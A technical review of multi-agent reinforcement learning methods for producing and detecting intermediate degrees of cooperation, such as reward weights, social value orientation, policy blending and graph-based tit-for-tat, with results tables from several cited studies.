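A reward weight sets how much another agent's reward counts in training, which is not the same as how much the trained agent will help. In the ring version of Collect, for example, A loses 1 point and B gains 2 for each coin A collects in its own room. With a weight of *w* on B's reward, collecting a coin changes A's training reward by 2*w* − 1.

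| Reward weight | Training reward per coin | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | collect none |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | collect none |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | collect none |
| 0.5 | 0 | every policy is equally good |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | collect all |
| 1 | 1 | collect all |

The optimal policy jumps from no help to full help at *w* = 1/2, and no weight makes collecting 40% of the coins the only optimal policy. Actual training may blur the jump, because a coin changes the reward very little when *w* is near one half, which leaves the learner with little signal. But a policy that ends up in between for this reason could have any intermediate degree of cooperation, so the researcher has not really chosen it.

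Weights can produce intermediate degrees when some cooperative acts are a better bargain than others. Willis and colleagues give an example that uses reward exchange, in which each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i'=s\,R_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

Dividing by *s* shows that this gives an agent the same incentives as a weight of 1 on its own reward and (1 − *s*)/((*n* − 1)*s*) on each other agent's reward.

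In their example, each player has a dollar and can put any part of it into a public fund. The fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest, then shares the total equally among the players. Suppose there are four players, and the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and doubles anything above that. After the exchange, a player who keeps a share *s* of its reward loses *s* cents for each cent it contributes and gets back 3/4 of a cent, or half a cent beyond the first 50. A player who keeps more than three quarters of its reward therefore contributes nothing. One who keeps between a half and three quarters contributes exactly 50 cents, and one who keeps less than half contributes the whole dollar. Although *s* varies continuously, it produces only three levels of cooperation because the fund has only two multipliers.

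### How much weight a game needs

Willis and colleagues use reward exchange to measure how severe a dilemma is. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share *s* of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. The level ranges from 1/*n*, where all *n* agents in effect train on the group's total reward, to 1. A high level means agents need only a little concern for each other to cooperate.

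To estimate it, they trained agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time, and then lowered *s* in stages. They repeated this with five sets of agents. The table gives the group's average reward in two seven-player games, with *s* converted into reward weights.

| Reward weight | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept (*s*) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
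| Commons Harvest | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | |
| Clean Up | | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples never recovers once it is empty, the reward nearly doubles between weights of 0.33 and 0.4 and then levels off. The standard deviation across the five runs was 171 at 0.33 and 45 at the next weight, as would be expected if some groups had already switched to sparing the patches at 0.33 and others had not. The change is more gradual in Clean Up. Selfish and cooperative agents both tend to clean the river there, but cooperative agents usually start at a lower level of pollution, so behaviour can vary by degree in how polluted the river gets before agents start cleaning.

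Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level to be between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange slightly lowered the group's reward. Further tests showed that this game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, because the group did best with one defector.

The same weight can also lead to different policies depending on where training starts. Willis and colleagues began with selfish agents to check that cooperation would emerge from an unfavourable start. When they instead began with agents that had only played alone, a slightly lower weight was enough for cooperation, although learning took longer. The self-interest level is therefore a cautious estimate of the weight a researcher needs.

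### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against others' with a measure called social value orientation. It is often expressed as an angle φ, with the combined reward

$$r'=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{others}}$$

An angle of 0° means concern only for oneself, 45° means equal concern, and 90° means concern only for others. Negative angles describe an agent that gains from others' losses. Below 90°, dividing by cos φ gives the earlier formula with a reward weight of tan φ, without changing which policy is best. Weights from 0 to 1 thus correspond to angles from 0° to 45°. The jump in the Collect ring remains, now at about 27°.

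A large angle makes cooperative behaviour more valuable, but the learner still has to discover it. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes a simulated car that earns one reward for its own trip and another when a pedestrian crosses in front of it. At first, training produced only aggressive driving, even at angles close to 90°. The simulated pedestrian was cautious, so the car had little chance to learn that braking could earn a reward. The researchers solved this by using, in the first half of training, a reckless pedestrian who always crossed.

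Learning can also fail because the reward depends on too many other agents. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained simulated vehicles on five road layouts. When every vehicle trained on the average reward of all vehicles, the success rate was zero on every layout, which they attribute to the difficulty of connecting one vehicle's behaviour with an average over so many. Training on the average reward of nearby vehicles gave success rates between 57% and 72% on four of the layouts, but only 6% in the parking lot.

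McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle as a target instead of a weight. They measure how rewards are actually distributed with the angle

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

and train each agent on its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between θ and its target. Of the methods described so far, this comes closest to training for a chosen degree, because the penalty depends on what happens in the game. It depends on the whole group's rewards, however, and not only on what the agent does.

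The agents trained in populations of 30 and played in groups of five. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a game with patches of apples that agents can destroy by overpicking.

| Targets | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 | −10 |
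| Identical | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied | 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Varied | 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Varied | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In the varied populations, a higher average target steadily raises the reward in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, the reward stays near zero up to 45° and then climbs steeply. Equal rewards of any size meet a 45° target, since everyone earning 1 gives the same angle as everyone earning 100. That may partly explain why equal concern achieved so little in Cleanup. Training may also explain why the change was more gradual in Willis and colleagues' Clean Up, where agents had already learned to clean and harvest alone before meeting other agents.

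Agents with the same target could still behave very differently. When all thirty agents had the altruistic target of 90°, most left the rewards to others while a few specialised in collecting them. On a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (equal rewards), these populations scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the varied populations at 75°.

McKee and colleagues examined one varied population per game, with an average target of 75°. Agents with higher targets were more cooperative, cleaning more pollution and more often sparing the last apple in a patch. But agents tended to act somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. This is not surprising, since an agent's own apples always count in full in its training reward, even at 90°.

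The exact degree of cooperation matters less when the aim is a variety of policies. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses different social value orientations to create a diverse set of partners, so that an agent trained with them is less likely to meet unfamiliar behaviour later.

Some researchers consider a single angle too crude. *SocialDriveGen* objects that it does not distinguish a reckless driver, who has little concern for anyone, from a selfish one, who has a great deal of concern for one person. Its solution is to use two separate axes. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a parameter for fairness:

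$$u=\big(\alpha\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward. If ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, so with α = 0.5 it gives rewards of 4 and 0 the same value as rewards of 2 and 2. With ρ = 0.5, the value of the unequal pair falls to 1, while that of the equal pair stays at 2. (The formula ignores inequality at ρ = 1, although Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the setting that does so.) They apply the formula to expected future rewards instead of immediate ones because two agents rarely collect something at the same moment. In their experiments, concern for others encouraged agents to contribute, and concern for fairness encouraged mutual contribution.

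### Blending two policies

Training a separate policy for every weight is expensive. Wang and colleagues train only a cooperative policy $\pi^c$ and a defecting policy $\pi^d$, and blend their action probabilities:

$$\pi^{\mu}=\mu\,\pi^{c}+(1-\mu)\,\pi^{d}$$

Here the degree of cooperation is the mixing weight μ, the weight given to the cooperative policy. If the cooperative policy moves left with probability 0.9 in a given state and the defecting policy does so with probability 0.1, a blend with μ = 0.75 moves left with probability 0.7. This is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy acts. Once the two policies exist, producing any degree in between takes almost no extra computation.

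Wang and colleagues tested the idea in Gathering and in a game of their own, Apple-Pear. Two agents move around a grid that contains an apple and a pear, and each step costs 0.01. The blue agent earns 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the red agent the reverse. An agent cooperates fully if it collects only the fruit it prefers, and defects fully if it takes both whenever they are worth the walk. They chose these weights for the two ends of the scale:

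| Game | Training | Cooperative policy | Defecting policy | Equivalent reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear | joint | 0.5 on each agent | 0.75 on itself, 0.25 on the partner | 1 and 1/3 |
| Gathering | separate | 0.5 on the partner | 0 on the partner | 0.5 and 0 |

They treated the games differently for practical reasons. An apple in Gathering is worth the same to both agents, so a joint learner with unequal weights might have one agent collect everything. In Apple-Pear they avoided weights of 0 and 1, because an agent whose own reward has zero weight learns to avoid all fruit, which distorts what its partner learns.

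As a result, the ends of the scale mean different things in the two games. The full defector in Apple-Pear was trained with a weight of 1/3 on its partner's reward, not far below the 0.5 used for the full cooperator in Gathering.

A short calculation shows why 1/3 is low enough. The joint learner's reward is 0.5 times blue's weight if the blue agent takes the pear, and 1 times red's weight if blue leaves it for red. With equal weights, leaving the pear is better (0.5 against 0.25). With weights of 0.75 for blue and 0.25 for red, taking it is better (0.375 against 0.25). If the weights add up to 1 and we ignore the cost of walking, the best policy switches when blue's weight is 2/3. The two policies that Wang and colleagues trained lie on either side of this threshold.

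They report, however, that agents' rewards changed gradually as they varied the weights. Walking costs may explain a little of this, because they make the switching point depend on each agent's distance from the fruit, and imperfect training may explain more. Either way, a gradual change in average reward does not guarantee that each policy behaves in an intermediate way.

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues blended eleven policies for each agent, with μ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This gives a grid of 121 possible pairs. They sampled pairs from the grid, played them against each other for 200,000 episodes and recorded the average rewards. Two patterns appeared in Apple-Pear, and Gathering gave similar results:

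- When both agents' degrees rose, so did the sum of their rewards.
- When one agent's degree stayed fixed, the other earned more by lowering its own.

Wang and colleagues conclude that blending can produce policies with a continuous range of cooperation degrees, and that both games are sequential versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The grid, which includes meetings between partial cooperators, is good evidence that a higher μ means more cooperation in these two games. But they claim only a ranking, so the policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than the one at 0.3 but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

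### When a blend achieves neither aim

The blending formula does not guarantee even that giving the cooperative policy more weight makes the agent more cooperative. For example, if the cooperative policy goes around an obstacle on the left and the defecting policy goes around it on the right, an agent that chooses between them at random at every step may move back and forth in front of the obstacle and do worse than either policy.

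Any task that takes several steps can raise the same problem. Suppose a cooperative act needs five correct steps in a row, and any step chosen by the defecting policy ruins it. If the agent chooses between the policies at each step with μ = 0.8, it completes the act with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it instead chooses one policy for the whole episode, with an 80% chance of choosing the cooperative one, it completes the act 80% of the time.

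An agent can also choose again every few steps. The middle row below is for an agent that chooses every five steps, assuming the act is equally likely to start at any of those steps. The act then depends on two separate choices four times out of five.

| Probability of the cooperative policy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at every step | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| Choose every five steps | 30% | 67% | 91% |
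| Choose once per episode | 50% | 80% | 95% |

An agent that chooses between the policies at every step would need a mixing weight of about 0.96 to complete the five-step act 80% of the time. The distortion grows with the length of the task. At μ = 0.8, an act that needs twenty correct steps succeeds about 1% of the time. Defection that takes several steps also becomes less likely to succeed. If an attack takes five uninterrupted steps, the agent at μ = 0.8 almost never completes one, so it may look peaceful without being helpful.

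The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that the two policies disagree at every step and that the agent cannot recover from a wrong step. In Apple-Pear, both policies collect a preferred fruit when one is nearby, so blending does no harm at those moments. An agent that steps in the wrong direction can usually turn back.

Choosing once per episode also lets a researcher calculate G for every degree without further simulation, provided the two agents choose independently. Their expected payoffs then follow Verhoeff's formula, with R, S, T and P taken from the empirical payoff matrix. The drawback is that the partner never faces a partial cooperator within an episode, only a full cooperator or a full defector.

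### Drawing from all-or-nothing policies

Le Gléau and colleagues chose a version between these extremes. They have policies only for vectors of zeros and ones, so an agent with the target vector (0.7, 0.2, 0), for example, turns each entry into a 1 with that probability and otherwise into a 0. It follows the policy for the resulting vector for five steps, then draws again. This agent helps both of the first two agents 14% of the time, only the first 56%, only the second 6%, and nobody 24%. Le Gléau and colleagues chose the five-step interval for stability and left other intervals to later work.

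Holding each choice for a few steps gives the agent time to finish short tasks, while a partner can still see a mixture of behaviour within a game. The best interval depends on how long a cooperative act takes. In a game where the nearest coin is usually twelve steps away, a five-step interval would often interrupt the trip. If the agent stands still during the interruption, it can resume the trip later, but if it wanders off, it has to start again.

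The main drawback is the number of policies each agent needs, which grows from 8 in a game of four to 512 in a game of ten and more than half a million in a game of twenty. Le Gléau and colleagues reduced this work in Collect by training one network to help another agent and rearranging its input to indicate which agent to help. This works because all the rooms and roles in Collect are alike.

Training only at the extreme weights, 0 and 1, loses no behaviour in the Collect ring, because any weight below one half has the same optimal policy as 0 and any weight above it has the same optimal policy as 1. In games where some parts of a contribution are more worthwhile than others, such as the public fund, an intermediate weight can produce a policy that contributes only the most worthwhile part. A mixture of full contribution and none cannot do this in any single round, because it contributes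 either everything or nothing each time.

### Giving the degree to a single network

Le Gléau and colleagues suggested training one network per agent, with the cooperation vector included in its input, to avoid training so many policies. They left this to future work, but two earlier studies had already done something similar.

Peng and colleagues drew a random angle between 0° and 90° for each simulated vehicle in each episode. They used the angle to weight the vehicle's own reward against other vehicles' rewards, and gave it to the policy as an extra observation, so one trained population could drive at any angle. They then tested several angles, giving all vehicles the same one each time. On a simplified roundabout, the share of vehicles that reached their destination peaked at a particular angle, so more concern for others helped only up to that angle. Their full method learns a good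 distribution of angles automatically. At a busy intersection, its success rate was 79%, compared with 60% for vehicles trained on their own rewards.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a matrix of reward weights, much like Le Gléau and colleagues' matrix of degrees. At the start of each episode, Baker randomly divided the agents into groups and had them share rewards within their group by random amounts. The policy took a noisy version of the matrix as input, so an agent could not be sure who shared rewards with whom.

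Baker used random matrices to teach agents to respond to each other, not to select degrees of cooperation. Baker then tested the agents in the original games, where every agent was fully selfish and certain of it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards ended up defecting. Agents trained with random matrices cooperated with each other, even though they no longer shared rewards, and defected more against a partner who always defected. A network given a weight of 0 can therefore still cooperate if it has learned in training that cooperating with a partner who reciprocates increases its own reward.

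Large language models can take such a number as input without any special training. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, put people's measured orientations into the prompts of eight models, which then played the Centipede Game. Two players take turns to stop or pass while a pot grows from 40 to 240, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. If nobody stops, the players split the pot evenly in one version of the game and get nothing in the other.

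With results pooled across the models, a higher orientation made stopping less likely at every turn except the last turn of the version that could end with nothing, where stopping is better for both players. The prompts also brought the models' choices closer to those of human players, reducing the average error by 36% in the version with the even split and by 25% in the version that could end with nothing. In the latter version, though, all but two of the models still matched people less well than a coin toss at every turn. The models had learned in which direction a change in orientation should shift their choices, but not reliably by how much.

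All three studies replace many policies with a single network, which reduces the computation needed. None has a reciprocal strategy choose the number given to the network during play, which is the use Le Gléau and colleagues intended. A single network also has the weaknesses of whatever that number represents. If it is a reward weight, even an ideal network for the Collect ring would switch from no coins to all of them at a weight of one half.

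### What each parameter controls

The table shows how many policies a researcher would have to train for one of two agents, assuming eleven levels of cooperation.

| Parameter | What it controls directly | Policies to train |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of resources | how much agents gain by defecting during training | 11 |
| Reward weight or angle | how much of its own reward an agent should give up for a given benefit to others | 11 |
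| Target angle | the distribution of rewards that an agent trains to bring about | 11 |
| Mixing weight | how often each policy chooses the next action | 2 |
| Probability in a random draw | how often the cooperative policy is in charge for a whole block or episode | 2 |
| Number given to one network | whatever the number stood for during training | 1 |

A reward weight is the natural choice for studying how agents would behave if they valued each other's rewards more, because the game then determines how much they cooperate. A random draw is better when a researcher needs cooperation to occur with a known frequency. In the Collect ring, an agent trained with a reward weight of 0.4 should collect no coins for its neighbour, while one that uses the cooperative policy in 40% of episodes should collect about 40% as many as a full cooperator does.

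## Estimating a partner's degree and answering it

To reciprocate in a Markov game, an agent has to infer from its partner's moves how cooperative the partner's policy is, then choose its own policy in response.

### Keeping an account of the partner's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that has only two policies and switches between them. They trained both in self-play, the selfish policy on the agent's own reward and the cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards. The agent then meets an unknown partner and plays a single game, so it has to respond before the game ends. They call the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

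1. The agent starts with the cooperative policy.
2. At each step, it compares the partner's action $a_2$ with the action $a_2^C$ that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it estimates the partner's gain from the deviation, $d = Q_2(s,a_2)-Q_2(s,a_2^C)$. These Q-values are the partner's expected rewards if both players cooperate from the next step on.
3. It adds *d* to a running total, the partner's debit, and continues to cooperate while the total is below a threshold.
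4. When the total passes the threshold, the agent follows the selfish policy for *k* steps. It chooses *k* so that the partner loses more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

Suppose α is 2 and each step of mutual defection lowers the partner's reward by 0.1 compared with mutual cooperation. Ignoring discounting, a debit of 1 leads to 21 steps of punishment, and a debit of 3 leads to 61. The agent is always either fully cooperative or fully selfish, but it measures defection on a continuous scale and sets the length of punishment accordingly.

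To estimate *d*, the agent runs copies of the game. The partner starts with its actual action in half of them and with the cooperative action in the other half. Both players then cooperate in every copy, and the difference in the partner's average reward gives *d*. This takes a lot of computation. A neural network could estimate the Q-values instead, but any bias would build up in the running total, and the network would have to be accurate about actions that cooperators never take.

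Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, with exact values, even a partner who knows everything about the game does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The main condition is that, from every state, the partner would lose more from a permanent switch from mutual cooperation to mutual defection than the largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor. The gain is divided by this factor because the punishment starts one step after the deviation. They also assume that the selfish policy is the partner's best reply during a punishment.

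They tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table gives average points per game. Safety and incentive compatibility mean the same as in the later work of Le Gléau and colleagues, who adapted both measures from this study.

| Strategy | Reward against a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive compatibility |
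|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The reciprocal agents earn nearly as much together as unconditional cooperators do, and a partner earns 33 points more by cooperating with a reciprocal agent than by defecting. A constant defector can still exploit the agent somewhat, because the agent returns to cooperation after each punishment.

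Grim switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the partner takes an action that Grim's own cooperative policy would not have taken. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earned 109 points, the same as a constant defector. Two cooperators from separate training runs can take different routes to the same coin, and Grim treats the difference as defection. The reciprocal agent compares values instead, so an equally good route adds nothing to the debit.

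Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners in Coins against a partner with a fixed strategy. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or a constant defector learned to take every coin. Those paired with approximate Markov tit-for-tat learned to cooperate, and both players earned more.

### Judging by the agent's own rewards

Keeping an account of the partner's gains requires seeing the partner's actions and predicting their consequences. A fisher who cannot see behind the headland can do neither, but can count the catch. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed a strategy that uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise defects:

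$$T=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is its long-run average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it earns by cooperating with a defector, and α now sets how lenient it is.

Their main test was a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on each side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperation means letting young fish swim across. Neither agent can see what the other catches. The strategy kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped constant defectors from exploiting it fully.

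Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards eventually stop depending on the starting state. With a cooperative partner, both players earn the full reward of mutual cooperation. A partner that pushes the agent's long-run average reward below *T* earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

The second guarantee does not cover milder exploitation, so small defections are the hardest to deter, as they are with damped tit-for-tat. If $\rho_{CC}$ is 3, $\rho_{CD}$ is 1 and α is 0.1, the threshold is 2.8. A partner who cheats just enough to leave the agent with 2.9 never triggers a punishment, however long the game lasts. In the account-keeping method, the same small gains would add up until they passed that method's threshold.

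The first guarantee assumes that an agent that mixes selfish and cooperative behaviour earns at least as much from a cooperator as an agent that always cooperates does. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that this assumption can fail when cooperation takes several steps, as it can for blended policies.

The agent returns to cooperation once its average reward has recovered. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

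They compared the two strategies in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Two cooperators just hit the ball back and forth. In a risky variant, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2.

| Game | Strategy | Reward against a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive compatibility |
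|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | Own rewards | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | Account of partner's gains | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Own rewards | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | Account of partner's gains | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In standard Pong, the simpler strategy does at least as well on every measure. In the risky variant, nine out of ten hostile points carry no penalty for the agent, so within 1,000 steps the simpler strategy often detects a defector too late. A partner then gets a higher reward by defecting against it than by cooperating. The account-keeping agent reacts to the expected effect of an action, which is the same in both games.

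People also tend to judge a partner by results. In an experiment that Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, one player divides money by choosing between a die that usually gives an even split and one that usually does not. The other player's response depends heavily on how the die lands, even though the choice of die is better evidence of intent.

### Reading a degree from a sequence of moves

Neither of these agents estimates a degree of cooperation. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to do so from recent images of the game, without access to the partner's rewards. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processes a sequence one image at a time and carries information forward. Part of it also learned to reconstruct the images, which made training faster and more stable.

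The network was trained only on sequences in which the partner followed either its cooperative policy, labelled 1, or its defecting policy, labelled 0. Its output is therefore the probability that the partner is a full cooperator. Wang and colleagues then tested it on partners that used blends of the two policies. Its average output rose almost linearly with the mixing weight, both in Apple-Pear, where each input had 3 to 8 images, and in Gathering, where each had 40 to 70.

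This result needs explaining, because a partner that is 80% cooperative differs from one with an 80% chance of being fully cooperative. It probably arises because each sequence contains few moments that reveal how cooperative the partner is. If there is exactly one, a blend with a mixing weight of 0.8 looks fully cooperative in four sequences out of five, and the network's average output is 0.8. If there are three and its output follows the majority of them, the average is about 0.9. Longer sequences make the extremes easier to tell apart, but they can also make a mostly cooperative partner look more cooperative than it is.

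The same partner can also look different depending on which policy the agent is using. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a separate straight line for each of the agent's policies to convert the network's output into a mixing weight.

The agent's reply is a form of continuous tit-for-tat:

$$a_t=(1-\eta)\,a_{t-1}+\eta\,\hat b_t$$

where $\hat b_t$ is the estimate of the partner's degree and η sets how quickly the agent follows it. The agent then adds a small fixed bonus, which Wang and colleagues call its reciprocation level, and blends its two policies to the resulting degree. They set η to 1 in Apple-Pear, which means no smoothing, and to 0.02 in Gathering. At 0.02, the agent takes about 34 steps to move halfway toward a new estimate.

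The bonus lets two defectors start to cooperate. With no smoothing, perfect detection and a bonus of 0.05, each agent sets its degree 0.05 above the other's last degree, so they reach full cooperation after 20 updates. Against a constant defector, an agent's degree stays at 0.05.

Wang and colleagues paired two such agents in all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts, and every pair reached full cooperation. In Apple-Pear, even two initial defectors did so within a few episodes, partly because the network tends to overestimate how cooperative a defector is. A defector near its favourite fruit moves exactly as a cooperator would. This error helps when both agents reciprocate, but it would hurt an agent whose partner never does. In Gathering, where the main clue is how often the partner fires its beam, cooperation took longer to develop.

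The agent also played against a partner that alternated between full cooperation and full defection, switching every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 in Gathering. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner might change again before the agent had recognised the previous change and adjusted.

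These are modest standards. The partner followed its schedule whatever the agent did, so an agent concerned only with its own reward would have done best by always defecting. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can follow a changing partner, but not whether its replies make cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The partners also used the two policies that supplied the network's training data, or blends of them. The network would have more trouble estimating a partner's degree of cooperation if the partner cooperated in an unfamiliar way.

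### Searching for a cycle of help

Even an accurate estimate is of little use to ordinary tit-for-tat in the ring version of Collect, where B can never return A's help.

Le Gléau and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparison with a search for cycles. Their graph-based tit-for-tat treats help as a flow through a network, like water through pipes, and looks for as much flow as possible that leaves an agent and eventually returns to it. In each round, agent A does the following:

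1. For each other agent, A applies a continuous tit-for-tat rule to the total help that agent gave in the last round, whoever received it. The result caps how much A will give that agent.
2. A applies the same rule to the help it received itself, which caps its total effort.
3. A builds a network in which a source supplies its total effort, each link can carry only a limited amount of help, and every link that leads back to A ends in a sink.
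4. A finds the maximum flow from source to sink. The amounts on its own outgoing links become its next degrees of cooperation.

In the following example, C stops helping in the second round and never resumes. For simplicity, the other agents copy exactly, without inertia or an incentive.

| Round | A helps B | B helps C | C helps D | D helps A | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
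| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C's payoff is again twice what it receives minus what it gives. In round 3, B stops because C gave nothing, and D stops because it received nothing. A continues for one more round because in round 2 B was still helping C and D was still helping A. Compared with cooperating, C gains 1 point in round 2 and loses 1 in every later round. A and D each help for one round without receiving anything.

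When there are alternative routes, the algorithm can go around a weak cooperator. Le Gléau and colleagues give an example with four players, each of whom can give up to 1 to the next player and up to 0.5 to the player after that. Player 2 gave only 0.6 in the last round, so player 1 gives player 2 only 0.6 and sends the other 0.4 directly to player 3. The full unit then returns to player 1 through players 3 and 4. This punishes only player 2, in proportion to its shortfall.

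There is often more than one way to achieve the maximum flow. Le Gléau and colleagues compared a standard algorithm with one that prefers longer cycles, which include more players. The second gave partners a stronger incentive to cooperate and protected better against defectors. But both had difficulty in games with several equally good cycles, such as some with three or five players, because the agents could not easily settle on the same one.

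In the coin-collecting game, Le Gléau and colleagues combined the algorithm with learned policies and compared it with three simpler strategies. The figures are in hundredths of a point per step.

| Structure | Strategy | Total reward | Incentive compatibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Selfish | 2.5 | −15.7 | 0.3 |
| Pairs | Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 12.5 | −1.6 |
| Pairs | Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 16.8 | −1.2 |
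| Ring | Selfish | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ring | Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Ring | Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Either | Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Ordinary and graph-based tit-for-tat perform about equally well when agents can help each other in pairs. In the ring, ordinary tit-for-tat earns 5.8, little more than selfish agents, while graph-based tit-for-tat earns 65.3, close to the 67.8 of unconditional cooperators. The graph-based version also makes cooperation worthwhile for the other agents and loses almost nothing to defectors.

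### When agents must detect cooperation themselves

The graph-based algorithm needs to know everyone's degrees of cooperation. Le Gléau and colleagues also designed a way to estimate them from observed actions. It uses two of the policies that each agent learned in advance, one for helping agent *j* and one for pursuing agent *i*'s own interest. If agent *i* takes action $a_i$ in state *s*, its estimated degree of cooperation toward *j* is

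$$\hat c_{ij}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{Q_{i\to j}(s,a_i)-Q_{i\to i}(s,a_i)}{V_{i\to j}(s)-V_{i\to i}(s)}\right\}$$

where the subscript $i\to j$ marks the values of the helping policy, $i\to i$ marks those of the selfish policy, and *V* is the value of the state under each. After every step, the agent moves its running estimate a tenth of the way toward the new reading. A similar formula, which compares only the values of states, estimates who is able to help whom.

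The next table compares agents that received the true degrees with agents that had to detect them. Both used the version of tit-for-tat with an adaptive incentive and random forgiveness.

| Structure | Degrees of cooperation | Total reward | Incentive compatibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | given | 62.8 | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Pairs | detected | 59.9 | −7.7 | −13.2 |
| Ring | given | 64.9 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
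| Ring | detected | 57.9 | −16.0 | −14.1 |

With detection, total reward falls only slightly, but the protection against defectors almost disappears. In the ring, the agents lose 14.1 to defectors, nearly as much as unconditional cooperators do (15.2), and other agents again do better by defecting. Total reward barely reflects this because it is measured in games where every agent uses the same strategy, and agents that cooperate with everyone do well together.

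Le Gléau and colleagues do not state whether the main comparison, which includes the 65.3 for the ring, used given or detected degrees. In that comparison, the safety and incentive compatibility of graph-based tit-for-tat are close to the results with given degrees and far from those with detected degrees, so the agents almost certainly received the true degrees. The comparison is good evidence that searching for cycles works when everyone's degree of cooperation is known, but it does not show that an agent can reciprocate from its own observations.

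Le Gléau and colleagues acknowledge that their agents struggle to detect cooperation but do not explain why. One likely cause is the formula. A Q-value assumes that the agent will follow the policy perfectly from the next step on, so a single unhelpful action hardly lowers it. If we ignore coins that disappear, an agent in the ring that stands still instead of collecting its neighbour's coin delays all future help by one step, which multiplies the value of that help by the discount factor γ. The selfish values are the same whether the agent waits or not, so they cancel out. The estimated degree is therefore γ, or 0.99 with a typical discount factor, even if the agent stands still for the whole game.

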